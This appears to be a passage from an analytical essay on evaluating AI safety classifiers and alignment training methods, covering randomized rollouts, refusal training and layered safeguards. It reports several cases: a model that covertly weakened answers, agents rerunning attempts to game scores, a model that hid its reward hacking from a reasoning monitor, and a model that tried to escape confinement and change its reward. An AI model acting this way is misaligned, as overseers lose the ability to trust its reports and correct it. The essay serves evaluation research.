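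The developer should assign whole accounts, not individual messages, to each classifier, because a refusal affects what the user writes next. But an attacker can open several accounts. If half of all accounts have the weaker classifier, someone with four accounts has a 94% chance of getting it on at least one. During the experiment, protection against such a person may be little better than with the weaker classifier alone. An average over all accounts would understate this risk, so red-teamers should attack the challenger before the experiment starts.

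A developer that wants to switch everyone eventually can still learn from a staged rollout in random order. It divides accounts into groups, draws lots to set their order, and moves one group to the challenger each week. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Each week, the developer can compare the groups that have switched with those still waiting. The first groups to switch risk encountering unknown faults in the challenger, while the last are exposed longest to the incumbent's known faults. The developer can stop the rollout if something goes wrong.

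The waiting groups help account for changes in traffic. If a group's refusal rate falls from 0.073% to 0.060% in the week it switches, the apparent improvement is 18%. But if students were revising for chemistry exams that week, and the rate in the waiting groups rose to 0.090%, the improvement was really 33%. The comparison becomes harder in later weeks, because fewer groups are waiting and attackers have had longer to study the challenger.

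Developers often stage their rollouts without randomizing the order. ITPro reports that Anthropic put new cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7 and planned to use what it learned to prepare a wider release of its more capable Mythos models. Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cybersecurity, so a failure would probably have done less damage. But a weaker model may also attract less determined attackers, which would make the safeguards look stronger than they would on Mythos.

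### Letting a few blocked cases through

A developer can also let through a small random share of what its incumbent would block and see what happens. Stripe, which processes online payments, did this to test its fraud detection. Blocking a payment hides whether it was fraudulent. Manapat, who worked on the system, noted in 2015 that blocking also spoils the data for training the next model, which then learns mostly from the kinds of fraud that the current one misses.

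Manapat gives an invented example in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk posted in 2018. Out of a million payments, a model scores 100,000 as too risky and blocks all but a random 5% of them. Of the 5,000 it lets through, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 flagged payments, so about 80,000 of the flagged payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments have low scores and go through as usual. The model therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

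Letting everything through at the same rate is wasteful, because a payment with the highest possible score is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends allowing more of the borderline cases, where the outcome is less certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. The estimate then has to account for the different chances:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the cases let through

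Here pᵢ is the chance that case i is let through, and yᵢ is 1 if it has the property being counted and 0 if it doesn't. A case with a 5% chance counts 20 times if it gets through and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. The method works only if every case has some chance of getting through and the developer records that chance.

The same formula works for a safety classifier. Suppose a filter for crude language flags 10,000 exchanges in a month, and the developer wants to know how many were harmless. The developer gives each borderline exchange a 10% chance of getting through and each high-scoring one a 1% chance.

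| | Flagged | Let through | Harmless among those let through | Weight | Estimated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline score | 2,000 | 200 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |
| High score | 8,000 | 80 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 280 | 124 | | 1,600 |

Without the weights, the developer would conclude that 44% of the flagged exchanges (124 of 280) were harmless. The correct estimate is 16%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1,160 to 2,040 exchanges, and most of that uncertainty comes from the four harmless exchanges with high scores. Stripe had the same difficulty when it tracked its model's performance over a rolling 90 days, because the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a very large weight entered or left the period.

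The developer can use the weighted data to score any number of challengers, including ones it hasn't built yet. This is an advantage over assigning users at random to one of two classifiers. But the scores assume that people would have sent the same requests under each challenger.

Repeated attempts are a more serious problem. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try one card ten times, so the payments aren't independent. Stripe's solution was to let through or block each payment session as a whole. For a safeguard, the choice of what to randomize also affects security. If a classifier let each blocked message through with a 5% chance, someone who sent the same message 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting it answered. The developer should therefore randomize once per account, though an attacker with many accounts could still benefit.

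Stripe could price its exceptions in dollars, and Manapat imagines a risk team deliberately allowing $10,000 of fraud a month for testing. A developer might accept similar exceptions to a crude-language filter, but not to a classifier that stops help with biological weapons. The developer also needs exceptions less than Stripe did, because it can replay blocked requests through an unprotected copy of the model. Releasing the answer to the user would add information only about what the user does with it, and with dangerous requests the risk comes from that use.

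### Harms too rare to count

Payment fraud is common enough to measure. Stripe's *How we built it* gives the rate as about one payment in 1,000, and cardholders report many of the frauds within weeks. Serious misuse of an AI model is presumably far rarer, and nobody notifies the developer when an answer has helped someone plan an attack.

Suppose a model using the incumbent method gives seriously dangerous help in one exchange in 100 million, and a challenger would halve that rate. A developer would need about 4.5 billion exchanges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test. It would also have to recognize every one of the roughly 68 dangerous failures expected across the two groups, but it would stop the experiment long before finding that many.

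Seeing no failures in live traffic isn't very reassuring. If n independent exchanges contain none, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 million exchanges without a known failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 33 million. This limit holds only if the developer would have noticed any failure, and the most dangerous failures are those that no classifier flagged.

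Live traffic can show how often a safety method refuses harmless requests, what it costs and how ordinary users behave, but it is poor evidence about catastrophic misuse. Developers could count milder violations, which are more frequent, but a classifier that catches more of the careless ones may be no better against a patient expert, so they have to get most of their evidence on severe harm by testing with deliberate attacks.

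### What users are told

Shadow deployment doesn't change what users receive, so the main consent question is whether the developer may use their conversations for testing. The other designs do change what users receive, and recent disputes suggest that people object most when they aren't told.

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive and emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder, users wouldn't clearly see the switch unless they asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose the model that suits them. OpenAI said the routing was meant to handle such conversations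 with extra care, which is a good reason to have the system but not to switch models without notice.

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards for its coding models drew a similar complaint. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may send suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, expects this to affect very little traffic, and is still calibrating its classifiers. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false alarms were locking people out of the newer model, and quoted a plan to add notices about the rerouting later.

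Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to a passage in the model's 319-page system card, it would give deliberately weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about developing cutting-edge AI (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage," and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science." Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible.

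In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because people can probe visible ones, and making those robust takes time. Invisible safeguards could be narrower and ship quickly with very few false positives, it said. The company concluded that this had been "the wrong tradeoff." Secrecy also makes false positives harder to count, because users who don't know that an answer was weakened can't report the mistake.

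Disclosure might change how people behave during a test, but if users will see a notice after launch, the test should measure their reaction to it. A developer can announce that it is comparing safeguards, show users every block or switch, and publish the results afterward without revealing which classifier guards which account. Third parties whom a failed safeguard could harm still can't opt out, so the developer should test only safeguards it has good reason to think are adequate.

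## Can alignment training methods still be compared?

To compare two alignment training methods, a developer has to train two models, because the training can't be detached from a model. A developer comparing two classifiers can instead run both on the same traffic in the same month.

### Two runs with one difference

The cleanest comparison changes only the safety method. Both runs start from the same partly trained model and use the same amount of computing power, the same order of stages and the same data for everything else. This is hard to arrange because developers usually mix alignment training with training for other skills. If one method needs more examples than the other, it either gets more training or displaces some of the other training. Settings that work well for one method may also work badly for the other, so the better-tuned method can score higher even if it is no better.

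Chance also affects the comparison. Two runs of the same method produce somewhat different models, because training shuffles the examples and often samples the model's answers at random. Suppose a method's safety score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily arise by chance even if the developer measured both models perfectly. Testing the two models on more questions wouldn't help, because it would give a better estimate of those models but not of the methods. Averaging four runs of each method would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.4 points, but few developers would pay for eight production-scale runs to settle one question.

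### Refusal training against safe-completions

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) tested refusal training, the established method, against safe-completion training, which OpenAI had built into GPT-5.

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness with two questions about igniting a material used in fireworks. Both asked for the same information, but OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded one in full and flatly refused the other. Safe-completion training teaches the model to judge its own answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Then, in reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related request earns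 a reward:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a serious violation of OpenAI's policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is a helpfulness score on the same 0-to-1 scale. Helpfulness includes both doing what the user asked and indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. The table applies the formula to invented scores for four answers to a borderline request.

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
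|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

No amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a flat refusal earns little. But the second and third rows are close. If the safety grader had given the response with the minor violation 0.7 instead of 0.6, that response would have earned 0.63, more than the overview, so the training result depends heavily on how the grader scores mild harm.

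Yuan and colleagues compared the methods on two pairs of models. For the matched pair, they trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same, intending only the safety method to differ. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. Those two also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

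The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an AI judge graded the answers. In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the two models were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

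OpenAI also hired people to compare answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Production pair: share of answers rated safe | 0.85 | 0.90 |
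| Production pair: judged more helpful | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The helpfulness figures are win rates, which don't add up to 100% because some comparisons were ties. The margin is 23 points in the matched pair and 24 in production, so the new method probably explains most of the helpfulness gain that ChatGPT users got. The safety results are harder to attribute. On malicious prompts, the AI judge found a 10-point gain in production but roughly none in the matched pair. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5's other improvements. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that safe-completion training works especially well in stronger models. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to build a version of GPT-5 with refusal training, completing a two-by-two comparison of method and model strength.

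Yuan and colleagues describe the matched pair as equally safe, although the reviewers' ratings differ by 3 points. If we treat each of the 2,000 prompts as one independent rating, 3 points is about three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which prompts happened to be chosen. It could still be due to chance in training, because the pair contains only one model of each kind.

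OpenAI developed both methods, ran the test and had already adopted the winner. It is hard to see who else could have run it, since outsiders can't train OpenAI's models twice. OpenAI also had years of experience with refusal training, which makes a carelessly built incumbent less likely than when an inventor reimplements somebody else's method. But the developer's choices of measure and material still matter, and several of them seem to favor the challenger:

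- The AI judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, with 1 for a flat refusal and higher scores for safety advice or useful alternatives. Safe-completion training rewards exactly those things. The challenger's gain of more than a point on malicious prompts therefore shows mainly that the training worked as intended.
- The judge applied OpenAI's content policies, and OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illicit behavior to fit the new approach.
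- The prompts came from people using ChatGPT, whose models had traditionally had refusal training. Some users had presumably learned to word requests so that those models would answer.

The human ratings largely avoid the first two problems, and the challenger won there too. I wouldn't expect the third to reverse the result.

In the matched pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly mild, and they found that unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A model could lower that share by adding mild failures, but GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers on those prompts. In the matched pair, the two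 models were equally safe on the biological-risk prompts, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

### A test bed that any method can enter

A matched pair compares only two methods, so each new method needs its own pair. A shared test bed can compare many methods under the same conditions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built one in 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship program and described it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They built it mainly to find out whether AI agents can do alignment research, but it is also one of the more carefully designed comparisons of training methods.

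The test bed covers ten alignment failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and flattery of the user's opinions. For each one, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed methods for up to 48 hours. Every method got the same budget, about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a high-end AI chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it had closed:

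closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes the whole gap on one benchmark but none on another therefore scores 0%, while a method that closes half the gap on each scores 50%.

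The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't told that each failure had a further benchmark. On that held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after each attempt and tried again, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. A researcher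 who had seen the failed check might have fixed the problem quickly.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward. Suppose all the methods were equally good, and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 150 would score about 8 points above its true value on average. The best of four, which is roughly how many human ideas there were per failure, would score about 3 points above. The agents would then appear to win by about 5 points even though their methods were no better. Scoring both sides' best entries on the held-out benchmark would remove most of this bias.

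Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

A second experiment in the same study compared human and agent ideas under more similar conditions. In 30 runs, agents started from a human idea that they could revise, and in another 30 they started from their own ideas. The two groups reached similar scores, so the human ideas were apparently about as good a starting point as the agents' own. Much of the gap in the first experiment may therefore have come from the chance to iterate.

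Methods with equal training budgets could also differ in their side effects. The check on general abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with the winning method for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer could easily prefer a method that fixed slightly less but kept the model more useful.

### From small models to production models

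Most researchers can afford to compare training methods only on small models. The target models in the test bed had 2 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and production models are generally far larger. The transfer test is encouraging, but it compared each selected method against a baseline of no further training. A developer choosing between methods needs to know whether they would rank in the same order on a large model. If method A closes 40% of the gap on a small model and method B closes 30%, both could still work on a large model, but B could close more of the gap there.

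Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production, in which they gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated behavioral audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

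The 65% result doesn't show that training on 2,400 examples achieves nearly as much as the full training. Sonnet was optimizing for that audit, and the result is the best of many attempts. Anthropic's production training presumably had many other goals, and the released model had to keep its good behavior through the rest of its training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

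Some evidence suggests that the later stages matter less than one might expect. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from before any alignment training and applied only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The resulting models closely resembled the production versions, which had also had reinforcement learning. This held for refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on programming tasks and behavior on 50,000 real user prompts.

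If that were generally true, developers could compare two sets of example answers at production scale without running the later stages. But the team warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. One reader objected that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak. The shortcut would also not suit safe-completions, which work mainly through the reward in reinforcement learning.

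### Starting models that have already learned from the incumbent

Both models in a matched pair should start without the methods under test, but such models are increasingly hard to find. The small models in the test bed already had instruction-following training from their developers. The "untrained" baseline therefore has some alignment training and lacks only the new method. A method that scores well there may be good at improving a model that already has such training, but much worse at aligning a model without it.

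Going back to an earlier stage doesn't fully solve the problem. Before any alignment training, a model goes through pretraining, where it learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. The web now contains many answers written by chatbots, including refusals, and much discussion of how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that such discussion in the training text affects how well aligned the resulting model is. Later training weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

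Refusals in web text blur the comparison between a training method and no safeguard, much as in the prostate cancer trial where most of the control group had been screened anyway. Suppose a model that had never seen a refusal would comply with 80% of harmful requests, and a training method would bring that down to 10%. If web text alone has already lowered the starting figure to 40%, the method's measured effect shrinks from 70 points to 30. The effect on a comparison between two methods is harder to predict, because a new method might benefit from the established method's refusals or might have to undo them. If future models will learn from the same web, though, comparing methods on models that have seen these refusals may be more realistic than comparing them on models that haven't.

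Researchers can control what a model has learned by training it from scratch. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) to compare safeguards for open models, which anyone can download and modify. One safeguard was to remove text related to biological weapons before pretraining. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, all with the same 6.9-billion-parameter architecture and the same number of tokens, 550 billion. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice to make up the total.

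The main competing method was circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and disrupts the internal activity that harmful material produces in a model. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to the unfiltered model and tested how much each version knew about topics related to biological weapons.

| Test | Which method did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
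| Scoring each answer without showing the alternatives | Filtering, slightly |
| Further training on related biology texts | Filtering, by more than a factor of ten in the training it withstood |
| Further training on unrelated, harmless text | Filtering |
| Questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer | Circuit breaking |

The methods have almost opposite weaknesses, though they look about equally good from the first two rows alone. Filtering keeps a model from learning certain information, so an attacker has to teach it from scratch, but the model can still use the information if someone provides it. Circuit breaking makes the model bad at using the information, but even ordinary further training quickly undoes this effect. Which method is better depends on whether attackers can retrain the model, as they can with an open one, or only talk to it.

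Because training from scratch is expensive, O'Brien and colleagues stopped when the unfiltered model could answer half of a standard set of four-option questions, and they never trained the models to hold conversations. The experiment therefore can't be used to compare ways of teaching refusals. Filtering may also be a poor way to teach them. In other studies, models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply.

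### Access to helpful-only models

When two models look equally safe, a helpful-only model can show whether their training made them safe or they know little that is dangerous. Suppose two training methods each produce a model that gives dangerous help on 2% of hard biology questions. If the helpful-only version gives dangerous help on 60%, both methods prevent most of it. If it does so on only 3%, we learn almost nothing about either method from the test.

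*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that a version of a model without safety training may never have existed. A developer that trains for helpfulness and refusals at the same time has to make a helpful-only model specially, which is one reason such a model is an inexact control.

Bowen and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI reviewed what companies had disclosed by early 2025. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it refused. Meta described testing models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. When a control model refuses requests, the underlying model looks less capable than it is, and so the safety training looks less important. OpenAI had reported detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safety training. Independent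 evaluators mostly saw only the finished models, probably because companies didn't give them the others. With only finished models, they can compare two companies' products but can't tell how much of the difference comes from alignment training.

### Models that recognize tests

A large language model may work out that it is being tested and answer differently, whereas a classifier generally treats a test message like any other. OpenAI has published excerpts of this sort of reasoning. In one, a model told not to write code considers writing some anyway, reasons that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and decides to follow the instruction.

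This can distort a comparison even when both models take the same test. Let a be the share of test questions that a model recognizes, and let u₁ and u₀ be its rates of unsafe answers when it does and doesn't recognize the test:

measured unsafe rate = a × u₁ + (1 − a) × u₀

Suppose two methods both produce models with u₁ = 2% and u₀ = 10%, but one model recognizes 20% of the questions as tests and the other recognizes 70%. Their measured rates are 8.4% and 4.4%, so the second method appears to produce about half as many unsafe answers. With real users, who aren't testing anything, both models would be near 10%. A training method can get this advantage by accident if its training examples look like typical safety tests.

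Recognition can also work in the other direction. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on tasks that had rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model did no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests unrelated to cheating or grading, and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when Anthropic added a message saying that the model would be graded and made the grader visible, it could get the model to misbehave on those tests too. A comparison would therefore have missed a large difference between the two models if its tests didn't mention grading.

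The Spanish technology site Xataka reports in *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* that Anthropic trained a model in 80 flawed environments, then put it through demanding simulations in which it tried to escape its confinement and change its own reward. Production models showed none of this behavior in the same simulations. This is a rare comparison of large models that were deliberately trained differently, though they probably differed in more than the 80 environments.

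Newer models seem to notice tests more often, which makes it risky to compare a new method in a new model with an old method in an old one. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that awareness of testing is much higher in Google's latest model, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results. Developers can measure test recognition separately for each method. In their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. Developers can also replay real users' prompts, which look less like tests, or compare the methods on the same questions with and without obvious signs of grading.

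### An accidental penalty at Google

In October 2026, Google reported a training accident that amounts to an unplanned comparison. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to score well without doing it. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google analyzed the effect on a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

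During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone judging the training by this reasoning alone would have called it a success. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks in which the model said nothing about what it was doing rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of these unacknowledged hacks roughly quadrupled.

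For comparison, Google had a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning its hacks. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't give the second run's hacking rate, and models often learn more shortcuts as such training goes on.

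The same thing could happen in a deliberate comparison of two alignment training methods. If one method penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning and the judge reads that reasoning, the method will look good whether or not the model behaves any better. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. A developer can't always know what each method has taught a model to hide, but it can check the model's work, for instance whether the code solves the problem or only passes the test.

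## Should a new method be tested as a replacement or as an addition?

A developer can often run a new method alongside the one it already uses. It then needs to know how many attacks the new method stops that the existing one misses. Most of the comparisons so far test only which method is better, as if the developer had to choose between them. The new method may be worth adding even if it performs worse than the existing one, and it may add little even if it performs better.

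The usual argument for running several safeguards is defense in depth, an idea familiar from nuclear safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. With the ten, the chance of a safety failure is one in ten billion, provided that all ten have to fail at once and that their failures are independent. Real safeguards may not fail independently.

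### How often two safeguards fail together

If two safeguards face the same attack and either can block it, the attack succeeds only when both fail:

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that the first and second safeguards fail to stop, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent, 1 if both safeguards fail on exactly the same attacks, and negative if each tends to fail where the other succeeds. The first term is the rate at which both would fail if their failures were independent, and the second adjusts that rate for the correlation.

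Suppose each safeguard fails on 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%. If the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, this adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, so both fail on 5.5%. A developer that assumed independence would expect the second safeguard to cut failures tenfold, but it would cut them less than twofold. Overlap matters even more for strong safeguards. If each fails on 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 raises joint failure about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

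The table applies the formula to an incumbent that fails on 10% of attacks and two invented challengers.

| Challenger | Fails alone | Correlation with incumbent | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works much like the incumbent | 8% | 0.8 | 7.3% |
| Works differently | 20% | 0 | 2% |

In a direct comparison, the first challenger beats the incumbent and the second does much worse. But adding the second to the incumbent cuts successful attacks by 80%, while adding the first cuts them by only 27%.

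A low correlation between two methods' failures doesn't guarantee that the challenger adds anything. Suppose the incumbent fails on 2% of attacks, and the challenger fails on those same attacks plus another 18%. Adding the challenger would stop none of the attacks the incumbent misses, but the correlation would be only 0.29, the highest possible with these failure rates. Developers should therefore report the joint failure rate itself, meaning the share of attacks on which both methods fail.

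### Why a second AI classifier may add little

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards failed together on 560 examples of dangerous actions by AI agents, such as commands that would expose passwords. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models used as safety classifiers.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected together if independent | Missed together |
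|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The first row implies a correlation of about 0.43. Both models in that row come from Anthropic, but choosing models from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other models' about as much as the Anthropic models' misses overlapped with one another.

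Yang also counted the dangerous actions that each addition caught after three language models had all missed them, summed over the four possible trios. The rules caught 86 and a fourth language model caught 22, although used alone they had similar miss rates of 13.9% and 13.3%. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because the language models already caught every additional action these rules caught. These figures treat a request for human review as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules' lead shrinks to 31 against 21.

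The result probably overstates how well the rules work. Their developers had tuned or corrected them using most of the same examples, and the rules missed 53% of the 87 dangerous actions from areas they weren't written for. On another team's dataset, where every safeguard missed most cases, the rules' failures overlapped noticeably with the language models'. Yang also didn't test against an adaptive attacker, and someone who knew the rules could write commands to avoid them.

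### Three meanings of failing together

Attackers who adapt write different prompts for different safeguards, so it is unclear what it means for two safeguards to fail on the same attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) distinguish three quantities to estimate in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*.

| Test | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Attackers adapt to each safeguard separately | Whether they can achieve the same harmful goals against both |
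| Both safeguards face the same prompts | Whether both fail on one prompt, which is what the formula describes |
| Attackers adapt to the complete combination | How often attacks succeed against the system that users would have |

A developer can't infer the third measurement from the first two. Alotaibi and Ahmed made all three for seven safeguards on two open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2. One was a guard model, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion parameters. The others were two detectors that read the main model's internal activity, two filters for unusual text, an instruction that encourages refusals, and a method that runs several altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority.

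Their most useful addition is a control, in which they ran the same automated attack on Vicuna three times with no safeguard and compared which of 100 harmful goals it achieved each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. Because no safeguard was present, this agreement must come from the rest of the experiment, most obviously from some goals being easier to achieve than others.

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, correlations ran from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest value is only 0.026 above the control, which varied from 0.564 to 0.658, so Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't show that any pair failed together more than the attack's own repeatability would produce. Without the control, a developer would probably conclude that these safeguards share weaknesses. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but only because the guard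 model stopped nearly everything and left few failures to correlate.

The second test shows another way to misread a correlation. On 800 shared prompts, two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Running the same prompts without a safeguard revealed this, because the results were identical.

How much each safeguard helped also depended on the attack. The second attack used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, and it made about one-thirtieth as many attempts as the first, so the table's figures can be compared only within a column.

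| Vicuna with | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Instruction encouraging refusals | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Against the first attack, the guard model looked indispensable and the instruction looked useless. Against the second, the instruction cut attack success by about two-thirds and the guard model barely reduced it. A developer that tested only the first attack would have had no reason to keep the instruction. But with the instruction, Vicuna also refused 39% of a set of harmless requests, up from 8%.

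### Estimates from parts and results for the whole

For the third test, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked complete combinations. With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison, so they also tested the six without the guard model. Separate tests of the six suggested that attackers would achieve 47% of their goals against the combination. Attackers achieved 57%, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard, so combining the six helped less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

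Combining the safeguards raised false refusals more than expected from testing them separately. In the separate tests, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards. The complete system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's answer, and others then react to the change. A calculation based on separate tests can't include these interactions.

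The age and size of the two models limit how far the figures apply to current systems, and nobody would deploy a chatbot that refuses 83% of harmless requests. The method also becomes less informative as models improve. Llama 2 refuses more readily than Vicuna, and without any safeguard the first attack achieved only 15% of its goals there. The control correlation then varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between runs, which is too widely for it to serve as a point of comparison. A current model with strong safeguards would probably leave even fewer failures to study. On Llama 2, the six safeguards combined also performed differently from what separate tests predicted, with attackers succeeding 6.3% of the time rather than 1.3%. I expect safeguards to interact like this in newer systems too, but the size of the effect is unknown.

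### Combinations that helped and combinations that didn't

Luo and Han gave each attack the same query budget against every safeguard. They also tested many combinations of safeguards on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Any safeguard in a combination could block a request.

| Classifiers screening requests | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
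| gpt-oss-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
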